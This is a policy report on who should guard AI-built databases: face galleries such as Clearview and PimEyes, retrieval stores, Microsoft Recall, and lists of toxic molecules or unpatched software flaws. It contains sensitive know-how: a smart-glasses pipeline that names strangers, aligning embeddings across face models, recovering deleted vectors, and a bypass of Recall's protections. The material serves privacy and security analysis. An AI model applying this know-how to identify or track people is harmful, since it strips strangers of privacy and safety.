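# Governing the databases that AI systems build: face indexes, linked identities and retrieval stores

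## How records become a searchable index

Many AI systems rely on a database that an AI model built. The model turns each photograph, post or document into a list of numbers, and software looks for the lists most similar to a query. Police use such databases to identify people in photographs, and companies use them to let a chatbot answer questions from internal files. The database is separate from the model, so someone can steal, sell, search or delete the database without touching the model.

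InsightFace, an open-source project, keeps a public collection of face recognition models. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) links to it, and *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026) uses one of its ready-made packs. Anyone can download such a model, but it only turns a photograph of a stranger into 512 numbers. It can't supply a name because it contains no list of people. To get a name, someone must first run the model over photographs of people they can already name, and keep the results. That collection is a gallery, and a search finds the gallery entry nearest to the stranger's numbers. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that if the stranger is not in the gallery, every candidate the search returns is a false identification, which at worst leads to a wrongful arrest.

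### The four parts

A system of this kind has four parts: raw records, an embedding model, a derived index and a search interface. Different parties often control different parts. Clearview AI, a US company that sells face search to police and national security agencies, is a good example because courts and regulators have examined how its system works.

Raw records are the photographs, posts or documents themselves. The publisher, such as a social media platform, usually holds the originals, and the operator (the body that runs the database) often keeps copies. Clearview stores its copies with an outside cloud host, according to the findings of fact in the UK Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

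The embedding model computes the list of numbers, which engineers call an embedding or a vector. The model consists of weights, the numerical settings that training produced, and contains no list of the people or documents it is later applied to. Its developer may publish it for download, as InsightFace does, or keep it and sell access. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested three text models, one that ran on the researchers' own machine and two that OpenAI and Mistral supplied over the internet. Clearview uses its own model.

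The derived index, or index for short, stores the embeddings, usually with pointers back to the records. In face recognition, each stored embedding is called a template, and the set of templates is called the gallery. The operator holds the index, sometimes on a service rented from a database company.

The last part is the search interface, where users submit queries and see results. The operator runs it and issues accounts, which give far less access than a copy of the index would. Clearview caps each search at 120 results, and it told Canadian regulators that no single user could browse the full database because users see only matches. That is true of its customers, but the cap doesn't limit someone who copies the index itself.

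### Building the index

Clearview starts by collecting pictures with scrapers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy each picture along with the page address, any caption and, for social media, the name and description on the profile. Face recognition never produces a name, so the name has to be copied with the picture or found on the page the picture came from. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), the company stated that it did not possess or maintain information about names or locations. The British findings, from a hearing in late 2022, list profile names among the data Clearview collects and put the share of images with location data at about 2%. Clearview's practice may have changed in between, but even without stored names, most users would be able to find a name through the page address.

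Next, software extracts the parts of each record to index. In photographs, it detects the faces. Clearview has discarded pictures without a face since 2022; before that, it kept them but didn't use them. In documents, the software splits the text into passages, either after a fixed number of characters, which can separate parts of the same idea, or where the subject changes.

Then the model embeds each piece, turning it into a list of numbers. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test of face recognition, shows a typical set-up, in which software crops and aligns each face to 112 by 112 pixels and a neural network turns those pixels into 512 numbers. No single number represents a readable trait such as eye colour. Instead, the network is trained to produce patterns across all 512 numbers that are similar for two photographs of one person and less similar for photographs of two people. Text models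 give similar lists to passages with similar meanings, so a search for "dismissal" can find a passage about firing someone.

Finally, the operator stores the result with a pointer to its source. Clearview keeps vectors in one store, page addresses and other details in a second, and pictures in a third. A shared identifier links the three, so the operator can trace a matching vector to its picture and page address.

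### Searching it

A search repeats the embedding step on the query and then compares the result with what is in the index. The usual measure for faces is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The answer is 1 when both lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

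Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. The query is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the gallery has two entries, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the denominator in the similarity formula is 1. The first entry scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The second scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The first entry is clearly the better match. Whether the second counts as a match depends on the threshold, the score below which the software discards a candidate. *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* uses 0.5, which would discard it. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for city surveillance that also runs on InsightFace, uses 0.35, which would report it to the person watching the screen. Neither threshold is wrong, but each was tuned on particular data and can't safely be carried over to other conditions. Pangelinan and colleagues fixed a threshold on good photographs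 and then searched with degraded ones. Scores fell throughout, and in the worst conditions the system found a match for fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery.

Clearview's customers get thumbnails in order of similarity, each with a green or amber circle and a button that opens the original page. If no candidate meets the threshold, they get no results. The software doesn't give a confidence percentage, and the customer decides whether two pictures show the same person.

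The query normally has to pass through the same model that built the index, because each model arranges its numbers in its own way. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) compared embeddings from one face model, ArcFace, with a gallery from another, AdaFace, and the right person came first in fewer than 1% of searches. They then used one group of people to compute the single rotation that best aligned the two sets of embeddings, and tested it on others. With the rotation, the right person came first in at least 98.5% of searches on each of three collections of photographs. An index may therefore be usable to someone who lacks its model, provided they can get some matching embeddings from both models to compute the rotation. The British findings state that Clearview's vectors are not transferable to another system. Rubab and colleagues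 did not test Clearview's vectors, but their result is a reason not to rely on that claim as a safeguard.

Comparing a query with every entry is simple and exact, but slow for a large index. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), an account of Meta's widely used search software, suggests that shortcuts, known as approximate nearest-neighbour search, become worthwhile at around 10,000 vectors. One kind sorts the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the few clusters closest to the query. With a million vectors in 1,000 equal clusters, a search that opens ten of them makes 1,000 comparisons to choose the clusters and 10,000 inside them, or 11,000 instead of a million. Another kind links each vector to some of its neighbours in a graph. As Musco (2026) describes in *Almost Navigable Graphs*, the search starts at some vector, moves to whichever linked vector is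 closest to the query, and repeats until no move brings it closer. Practical versions keep several routes open to avoid getting stuck. The most popular graph method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), adds upper layers of long-distance links for the first few jumps. Approximate search sometimes misses the true nearest entry, so an empty result does not prove that a person is absent. But it is much faster, and Douze and colleagues describe an index of 1.5 trillion vectors that answers a query in about a second.

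### How much space an index needs

Computers commonly store each number in an embedding in 4 bytes, so a face embedding of 512 numbers takes 2,048 bytes. Sixty billion of these embeddings take about 123 terabytes.

These figures are realistic. Clearview's vectors have 512 numbers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, and its collection had passed 60 billion images by February 2026, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*, a company profile, puts the collection at 70 billion images, whose vectors would take up 143 TB, assuming one face per image. Solidigm (2024), a maker of storage drives, has announced a drive that holds 122.88 TB, exactly enough for 60 billion vectors of 2,048 bytes each.

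The templates for 60 billion faces would fit on one device, so they would be much easier to carry off than the photographs. At an assumed 100 KB each, the photographs would need 6,000 TB, about fifty times as much storage. Graph links and pointers add to the size of the index, while compression reduces it. Faiss, for example, can store each number in one byte instead of four, which would reduce the templates to about 31 TB with some loss of accuracy.

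An index of text documents, by contrast, can be larger than the documents themselves. The models that Elaasar and Lopes tested produce 768 to 1,536 numbers per passage. These take up 3 to 6 KB, far more than the 60 to 80 characters of each passage in their experiment.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

The same techniques let a language model answer from documents it never saw in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a document store, the retrieval corpus, for relevant passages and gives them to the language model to use in its answer. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, describes the usual steps. The operator splits its documents into passages, embeds them and stores the vectors together with the text.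 When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and a search component, the retriever, finds the passages whose vectors lie closest. Software then sends the question and those passages to the language model. The process repeats for each question and does not change the language model's weights. However, a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the retriever may miss a passage that is logically relevant to the question but does not resemble it. The model may also include things it learned in training, even when the operator wants it to use only the documents. Users often see only the finished answer, so the search is easy to overlook.

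### Index entries and model weights

Both an index and a set of weights can contain information about a person. An index entry is a row with an identifier, so the operator can find it, read the record it points to, and correct or remove it without changing the other rows. In a model, training repeatedly adjusts the same weights in response to a vast number of examples, so whatever the model has memorised about one person is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. The Datenschutzkonferenz counts this difference in favour of RAG, because entries in the vector database are easy to update, delete and disclose to the person they concern, unlike what a language model has learned.

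A model's weights can hold more information about faces than the opening example suggests. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) converted face embeddings into the format of a general model trained on images and text, and the converted embeddings kept enough information about identity to pick the right name from 500 candidates. The link between name and face presumably came from captioned pictures in the training data. A stranger with no such pictures online could not be identified this way, but for well-known people a general model may partly replace a gallery, and it has no row that anyone could delete to remove a person.

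Deleting a record may not remove its vector from the index. HNSW search depends on the links between vectors, and removing one can break the routes to others, so software commonly marks the entry as deleted and skips it in later searches (*Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, 2026). In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 records into ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500 through its normal delete function. Searches no longer returned them, but all 500 vectors were still in the file on disk, practically identical to the originals, and embedding inversion (reconstructing a record from its vector) recovered part of the text. Faiss can remove entries from some of its other index types, but its HNSW index has no delete function. An operator can still remove a single entry, for instance by rebuilding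 the index without it, but an empty search result does not show that this has happened.

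## How to tell whether the index or the model carries the risk

A search system needs both a model and an index, but someone who wants to prevent harm often has to choose which to guard. A removal test can help with that choice. It compares the harm someone could still do with the model but not the index to the harm they could do with the index but not the model. The test is new to this report and is not an established method, but it is close to the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes marginal risk as the harm an openly released model adds to what people could already do with existing tools, such as web search.

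| | Harm disappears without the model | Harm remains without the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm disappears without the index** | Both are needed, so guarding either one is enough | The index carries the risk |
| **Harm remains without the index** | The model carries the risk | Either one is enough, so both need guarding |

The test only works if it allows for replacements. Someone who loses a public face recognition model can download another in minutes, so taking away one copy does little to reduce the harm they can do. The test should measure how much harm a determined person could still do after replacing whatever they can, and how much time and money that would take, so the answer is usually a matter of degree.

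### What decides the answer

The most important consideration is whether people can still obtain the raw records. If the records are public and stay public, an index saves its owner some work that anyone else could repeat. But web pages go offline and people make their accounts private, so an old index may hold records that nobody can collect any more. An index may also hold records that were never public.

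The index's coverage (the share of relevant people or documents it contains) and freshness (how recent its entries are) also matter. A face index that covers half of a city's residents will miss the person sought about half the time. A list of home addresses goes out of date as people move, while a face template stays useful for years. Someone who rebuilds an index today gets newer records, but not those that people have deleted since the original was built.

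Another model may be able to work with the same index. Vectors alone are awkward to use without the model that made them, though Rubab and colleagues got around this for faces with a single rotation. Many indexes also store the original text or pictures alongside the vectors. A thief can read or view these directly, or embed them again with any model, so taking away the original model does little to make the index safer.

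Finally, the risk depends partly on whether leaked information can be made useless, because nobody can recall copies of an index or of a model's weights. A company can reset a stolen password and a programmer can fix a flaw, but people can't change their faces after a face index leaks.

### What rebuilding costs

Embedding text is cheap. Suppose an index holds a billion passages of 200 tokens each, where a token is a word or part of a word. That is 200 billion tokens, roughly thirty times the length of the English Wikipedia. When OpenAI launched its small embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, in January 2024, it charged 0.02 dollars per million tokens. At that price:

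1,000,000,000 × 200 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.02 = $4,000

Each passage's vector has 1,536 numbers of 4 bytes each, so the vectors take up about 6 TB in total, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even at ten times the price, the bill would be 40,000 dollars, which many companies and criminal groups could afford.

Bandwidth isn't much of a barrier either, even for photographs. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could download 6,000 TB, the size assumed earlier for 60 billion photographs, in about eight weeks. Websites are a bigger obstacle in practice, because they limit how fast a program can fetch pages, block programs that exceed the limit and put many pages behind a login. Someone who can't get into a hospital's systems can't reproduce its notes, however much computing power they have. The barrier to rebuilding an index is therefore usually access to the records rather than computation.

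An important exception is a list whose entries have already been checked. A model can propose new entries easily, but it may take a laboratory or an expert to find out which are correct. A thief who steals the checked list avoids that work, which someone with only the model would have to repeat.

### Microsoft Recall

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds, recognises the text in it and lets users search for things they saw earlier. It does this on the user's own computer. The version Microsoft previewed in 2024 stored the recognised text in an unencrypted database.

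Security researchers soon showed how exposed that database was. Kevin Beaumont ran an off-the-shelf data-stealing program on a computer with Recall, and Microsoft's security software detected the program but removed it only after it had taken the data (Willison, 2024). Malware no longer had to search the whole computer, because a single file held much of what the user had typed or viewed. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) called the database trivially easy to steal. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that extracted its contents, and Microsoft put the launch on hold that June, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

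The removal test clearly shows that Recall's store carried the risk. Without the store, Recall's models can read only what is on the screen at the moment. They can't recover last month's screens, because in most cases nothing else recorded them. Spyware could start taking its own screenshots, but it would begin with no history. Without the models, a thief could still have got nearly everything from the 2024 store by opening the screenshots and searching the text for a bank's name with ordinary software.

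Microsoft's response fits this, since it kept the search function and rebuilt the store. Its first step, described in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, was to decrypt screenshots only after the user had authenticated. The full redesign followed in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Recall stays off unless the user turns it on. A security chip protects the encryption keys, and searches run inside an enclave, a walled-off part of memory that even an administrator can't read. Microsoft encrypts the vectors as well as the screenshots, on the grounds that vectors may refer to private information. Other changes make the store smaller. A filter tries to keep out passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers, and users can limit how long Recall keeps screenshots or delete everything from a chosen app.

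Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025, and in 2026 Hagenah found a way around the new protections. According to iTnews, he considers the encryption sound and did not attack it. His new tool, which needs no administrator rights, waits until the user has unlocked Recall and then inserts code into the program that displays the results, which runs outside the enclave. Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March, and on 3 April Microsoft closed the case, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented security design.

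Microsoft has a point, because any search tool has to show readable results to its user, and malware running under the user's account can already do a lot of damage. But without Recall, that malware would have no archive of past screens to take. Two other findings are harder to explain as part of the design. Hagenah could extract some screenshots and metadata without authenticating, although Microsoft had written that screenshots are available only after authentication. He could also delete Recall data from a standard account without authenticating, which might destroy evidence after a break-in. The OECD lists the extraction problem in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards (*Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul*, 2026).

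A more radical option is to store less. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, reports that Microsoft is testing an app that saves only what the user selects, which would leave much less to steal. However, WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reports that Pantheon has no launch date yet and is a cloud programme, so its data would presumably be stored at least partly on Microsoft's servers.

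### A list of toxic molecules

Recall's store is nearly irreplaceable and its models are ordinary. A well-known drug discovery experiment had the opposite pattern. It produced a list of a model's own proposals, not an index of existing records, but the removal test works the same way.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of how easily someone could misuse a model that designs medicines. The model normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, but the researchers made it favour them. In under six hours on an in-house server, it produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold, including some known chemical weapons and many new molecules. The researchers did not make any of them.

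If the researchers delete the list but keep the model, anyone with access to the model could produce a similar list in an afternoon, at almost 7,000 candidates an hour. The researchers recognised this, writing that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. If they delete the model but keep the list, a chemist could still use the candidates without knowing anything about machine learning. Both the list and the model therefore need to be guarded.

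The model is still the greater worry. A list is finite, and a government that obtained a copy could watch for the chemicals on it. Someone with the model could then generate different ones.

Neither the list nor the model is a weapon, because the entries are predictions, many may be wrong, and a would-be poisoner would still have to obtain ingredients and make the substance. Deleting a list of laboratory results, by contrast, would set a malicious person back by much more than six hours, because the model can't repeat the laboratory work. A model also has to learn about toxicity from measured data in the first place. Proposals for tiered access to biological data rest on similar reasoning.

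### Software flaws waiting for a fix

Lists of unfixed software flaws fall between these two cases. AI models now find large numbers of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, reports what it finds to the people who maintain the code, and tracks those reports in a public ledger.

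Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 to maintainers across 680 projects, and maintainers had released patches for 629.

Press coverage has often used a lower number. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had gone to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of numbers and explains that the 217 are those of the 629 that the ledger marks as fixed. The 629 figure is the better guide to the danger, because what matters to an attacker is whether a patch exists, not how the ledger labels it. That leaves 4,458 reported vulnerabilities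 with no known patch.

The public ledger would not help an attacker much. Until the deadline for public disclosure passes, each entry shows little more than a hash, a fingerprint that software computes from the full report. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the report, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that it matches the hash. The hazard is in the private full reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists their contents, which include where each flaw is and how to reproduce it. Anthropic has these reports, and the outside firms and maintainers have the ones they work on, so a thief could try several places.

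For the flaws they list, the private reports are more dangerous than the model. If the model disappeared and the reports remained, an attacker could go straight to exploiting the flaws. If the reports disappeared, an attacker with a comparable model could search for the flaws again, because the raw records, in this case the code, are public. That attacker would still need computing power and people to check the results, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits its own pace.

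Not every entry would be useful, however, so a thief would have to sort through them, as maintainers do. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the independent check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that, of 34 reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

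A stolen list also loses value over time, in two ways. When a maintainer releases a patch, the flaw stops being dangerous for everyone who installs it. When somebody else finds the same flaw, it stays just as dangerous, but the thief no longer knows anything special. If p is the share of flaws patched each month and r is the share that others rediscover, a simple model of what remains after t months is:

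share still unpatched = e^(−pt)

share still unpatched and known only from the list = e^(−(p + r)t)

The published counts allow a rough estimate of p. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, maintainers patched another 532, or about 97 a month, while the number waiting averaged roughly 2,980. That makes p about 3.3% a month, so it would take around 21 months for half of the flaws on a stolen list to be patched. The estimate is rough because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November and many reports were only weeks old, so older or more serious flaws may be patched faster.

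Nobody has published a figure for r. If it were 10% a month, then after six months 82% of the flaws would still be unpatched, but only 45% would be both unpatched and unknown to anyone without the list. The advantage of owning the list would have fallen by more than half, even though the danger to the public would have fallen by less than a fifth.

VulnCheck argues that rediscovery is already common because ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. But Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the increase doesn't show how often outsiders find the same bugs. A better example is a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. According to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure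 policy timelines* (2026) states that rediscovery is rising as models improve, though it gives no rate.

Because of this, from January 2027 Anthropic will make serious flaws public 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. The change makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaws on their own. But if maintainers keep patching about 3% a month, most of the flaws it covers will become public before they are patched. Anthropic plans to agree on longer timelines for software that is hard to update, and the new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

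So far, attackers have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck's tone is harsh and, as KIberblick points out, it sells vulnerability data, but its count is reassuring about the flaws that are already public. The count doesn't show what would happen if someone stole the unpublished reports. Those reports need protection more urgently than the model does, although each one matters less once users have installed the patch. The model will remain a concern for longer because it can also find flaws in code that nobody has written yet.

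### When live search replaces the index

A serious objection to guarding indexes at all is that a capable model with live web search can look up records on demand, so it doesn't need a prepared index. If that is right, rules about indexes will mostly burden the operators who follow them, while anyone with a good AI agent gets the same results.

The objection holds for a search for one named person whose records are public, since language-model agents can already link such records, as a later section describes. It also holds for flaws in open-source software, where a model can examine the code directly. It does not hold for Recall, because no web search will find what was on someone's screen last month, or for confidential files and deleted pages. Nor does it hold for a photograph of a stranger, unless the agent can use a face search service, which relies on an index run by somebody else.

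A web search engine is a huge prepared index. An agent that uses one depends on the search company, which can refuse requests, keep logs or remove pages from the results. A person searching a stolen index on their own computer faces none of those controls.

Scale also matters, because a live search usually starts from one target, while an index lets someone search across everyone in it, for example to find who appears in photographs of two different protests. If an agent needed a dollar's worth of computing to investigate one person, checking a million people would cost a million dollars, whereas comparing a query with a million stored vectors costs almost nothing. At one cent per person, the agent's total would fall to 10,000 dollars. As agents get cheaper, the objection will apply to more cases.

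Scholars disagree about whether the law should regulate datasets separately from what people do with them. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that the law should focus on the harm and risk from using data, without special rules for categories of sensitive data, because software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary records. His argument is strongest where the records are public and anyone can repeat the inference. It is weaker for a store like Recall's, where keeping the data in one place creates a risk before anyone uses it.

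Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*, argue that datasets should be managed throughout their existence. They examined about 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. The creators of two of the collections withdrew them in 2019, but researchers went on using them through copies and through other datasets and models built from them. This supports giving someone continuing responsibility for a dataset, but it also shows that withdrawing a dataset achieves little once other people have copies.

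## Face databases and what searching them does

In face search, as in Recall, the stored records are harder to replace than the models. PimEyes and Clearview AI run the best-known galleries of faces from the web. PimEyes sells searches to anyone, while Clearview AI sells them to government agencies.

### From a photograph to a name

Suppose someone photographs a stranger at a concert and uploads the picture to PimEyes. The site searches its gallery and shows other pictures that seem to contain the same face, each with a link to its source page. PimEyes doesn't supply a name, so the user opens the links until they find one in a staff page, a news caption or a wedding announcement.

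Connecting a face to a name can take very little effort. In 2021 a CNN reporter searched for colleagues, with their permission, and in several cases needed only a click or two to do it, according to ABC 17 News' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*. Michigan Public (2023) describes TikTok videos, with many millions of views, in which people use PimEyes and other search tools to name strangers, such as a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert.

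Two programmers in Poland founded PimEyes in 2017. Its software crawls the web for photographs of faces. The latest figure for its database is about 3.5 billion face images, according to Archivarix, a directory of search tools. Archivarix isn't a strong source, but the figure is plausible, since in 2022 PimEyes' chief executive put the maximum at about 2.1 billion faces, according to the investigative group Bellingcat. Archivarix also reports that the images come from sources including news articles and personal websites, but not from social media or video sites. However, journalists who tested PimEyes in 2020 found social media photographs in the results.

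PimEyes says its service is for personal use only, but Bellingcat points out that nothing stops a user from uploading a photograph of somebody else. A free search shows only that matches exist, and users pay to see the pages where they appear. CPO Magazine's *PimEyes Face Search Engine Alarmingly Thorough and Accurate* puts premium subscriptions at $90 to $300 a month. It also describes a test in which the New York Times searched for its own reporters and found decades-old pictures of them and their faces in blurry crowds.

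Clearview works similarly but collects from more places, including social media, news sites and websites that publish mugshots. Its gallery held 3 billion images in early 2020, according to Fortune (2020), and more than 20 billion two years later, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, puts it at over 60 billion in May 2025. The company's current profile gives a figure of 70 billion, an average of more than eight images for every person alive, though a person with a public Instagram account may have hundreds and another person none.

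Clearview's early clients included Walmart and the NBA, but a legal settlement has since closed the service to most private companies in the US. By March 2022, Clearview had 3,100 clients in US law enforcement. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that the company has built a prototype that, after matching a face, would automatically research the person's background and associates.

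### Why the gallery is the scarce part

Both the model and the computing power are readily available. ROC (2025), a US vendor, reports that its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware in a government test. At that speed, comparing a face with 60 billion templates one by one would take about two hours, and the shortcuts described earlier would make the search much faster.

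The gallery is much harder to get. Clearview and PimEyes both started in 2017, yet PimEyes' gallery is about a twentieth the size of Clearview's. Better software can't make up for the difference, because PimEyes can't match a stranger to a photograph it never collected. A new competitor would also face the scraping limits and deleted pages described earlier.

*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview itself argues, in its dispute with the UK's data protection regulator, that an order to delete data could end its business. A company fighting an order has reason to exaggerate the damage, but the argument is believable, since Clearview would still have its model and engineers but little to search.

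A few organisations have had galleries with the advantage of including names. Facebook held templates of more than a billion users and announced in 2021 that it would delete them. Governments hold passport, visa and arrest photographs along with names, dates of birth and official identity numbers.

But a person can identify a stranger without owning a gallery if somebody else sells searches of one. Two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated this in 2024 with a project called I-XRAY. One of them wore Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which look like ordinary glasses and can stream video to Instagram. A program processed the stream, picked out faces and ran them through PimEyes. A language model then inferred the person's name from the pages PimEyes returned, and the program looked up that name on websites that sell home addresses and phone numbers. The results appeared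 on the student's phone while the stranger was still there.

The students connected existing services without building a gallery or training a face model, and what they added was mostly speed. They did not release their code, and they published instructions for removing oneself from the search services. Their video shows only selected encounters, so it can't show how often the system found nothing or picked the wrong person. It does show that PimEyes was the hardest step to replace. Protecting a gallery from theft is therefore not enough if its operator will run a search for anyone who pays.

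### How errors grow with the gallery

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, between the owner's template and the face in front of the camera. A search of a gallery makes one comparison for every template in it, so even a tiny false match rate (FMR) can produce many errors. If a gallery has N templates and none of them belongs to the person in the photograph:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

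expected number of false matches = N × FMR

In the first formula, 1 − FMR is the chance that a single comparison is correct, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N are. The table assumes an FMR of one in ten million throughout. It includes the largest gallery in US government tests and the gallery used by Mobile Fortify, a US immigration app.

| Gallery | Templates | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
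|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Largest US government test | 12 million | 1.2 | 70% |
| Mobile Fortify | 200 million | 20 | almost 100% |
| PimEyes | 3.5 billion | 350 | almost 100% |
| Clearview | 60 billion | 6,000 | almost 100% |

The percentages are based on the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that one false match makes another no more likely. Real errors come in clusters, because siblings resemble each other and a lookalike with fifty pictures online can cause fifty false matches. For the same total number of errors, clustering means that more searches return no false matches and others return many. The expected numbers are correct even if errors aren't independent, as long as the FMR is the right average for the photographs in question. The figure of 6,000 is therefore more robust than the percentages, though the 6,000 pictures might show only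 a few hundred people.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. To get back to 0.1 expected false matches with 60 billion templates, Clearview would need an FMR of one in 600 billion, which is 60,000 times stricter. That rate would be hard to verify, because comparing a million people with each other makes about 500 billion pairs, in which a tester would expect roughly one error. A stricter threshold also misses more people who are in the gallery.

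The other remedy is to rank the candidates and show only the best. The right person's pictures usually score higher than a lookalike's, so if the gallery contains good pictures of that person, they come first and most of the 6,000 never appear. This works badly for people who aren't in the gallery, because the best lookalike among billions of faces may be very convincing. A bigger gallery is more likely to contain the right person, but it also makes the best lookalike harder to recognise as a wrong match.

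The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests two kinds of search, which it calls identification and investigation. In identification, software applies a threshold. Investigation has no threshold, so the examiner who reviews a fixed number of candidates is the only protection against a false match. The biometrics company Neurotechnology explains that such a search counts as successful at rank ten, for example, if the right person is among the first ten candidates. NIST (2021) reports a false negative identification rate, which is the share of searches that miss a person who is in the gallery, and a false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return somebody.

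The best software has become very good at finding people who are in the gallery. NIST reported in 2018 that the best algorithm failed in 0.2% of searches of a gallery of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% in 2014. In the August 2026 results, the French company IDEMIA came first in most scenarios, including mugshot searches of a gallery of 12 million people, according to its US arm, IDEMIA Public Security (2026). On border photographs, its algorithm made over 40% fewer identification errors than the version it submitted in 2025.

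These are a vendor's descriptions of its own results, though NIST ran the test. More importantly, visa photographs and mugshots are mostly posed and well lit, and a gallery of 12 million is one five-thousandth the size of Clearview's. Good results under those conditions are weak evidence of how well a search would work with a blurry picture from a shop camera and 60 billion images from the web.

### Mobile Fortify

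Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, gives its officers an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches about 200 million images. The results include the person's name, date of birth, nationality and any deportation order from an immigration judge, according to user manuals cited in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The images and records come from the State Department, the border agency, the FBI and the states.

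Unlike Clearview, the app gives an officer an answer instead of a list of web pages to check. ICE has told lawmakers that this answer is a "definitive" determination of immigration status, and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. But when agents scanned a woman they had detained in Oregon in 2025, the app returned two different names, both wrong, according to a border official's testimony obtained by 404 Media (*ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*). One case doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that the app's answers aren't always definitive.

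Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government over the app in January 2026. They allege that agents have used it more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. If 1% of those scans had returned the wrong person, there would have been more than 1,000 false matches, but the government hasn't published the actual error rate.

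The plaintiffs also allege that people can't refuse a scan and that the government keeps every face image and fingerprint for 15 years, including those of US citizens, which would mean that every search also adds to the government's records. In one case they describe, agents handcuffed a Chicago man, Jesus Gutierrez, who had told them he was a citizen but had no identification with him. They put him in an unmarked car and scanned his face, then let him go when the scan confirmed his citizenship. The plaintiffs object that agents scan people first and look for a lawful reason to hold them afterwards, which more accurate scans would not fix.

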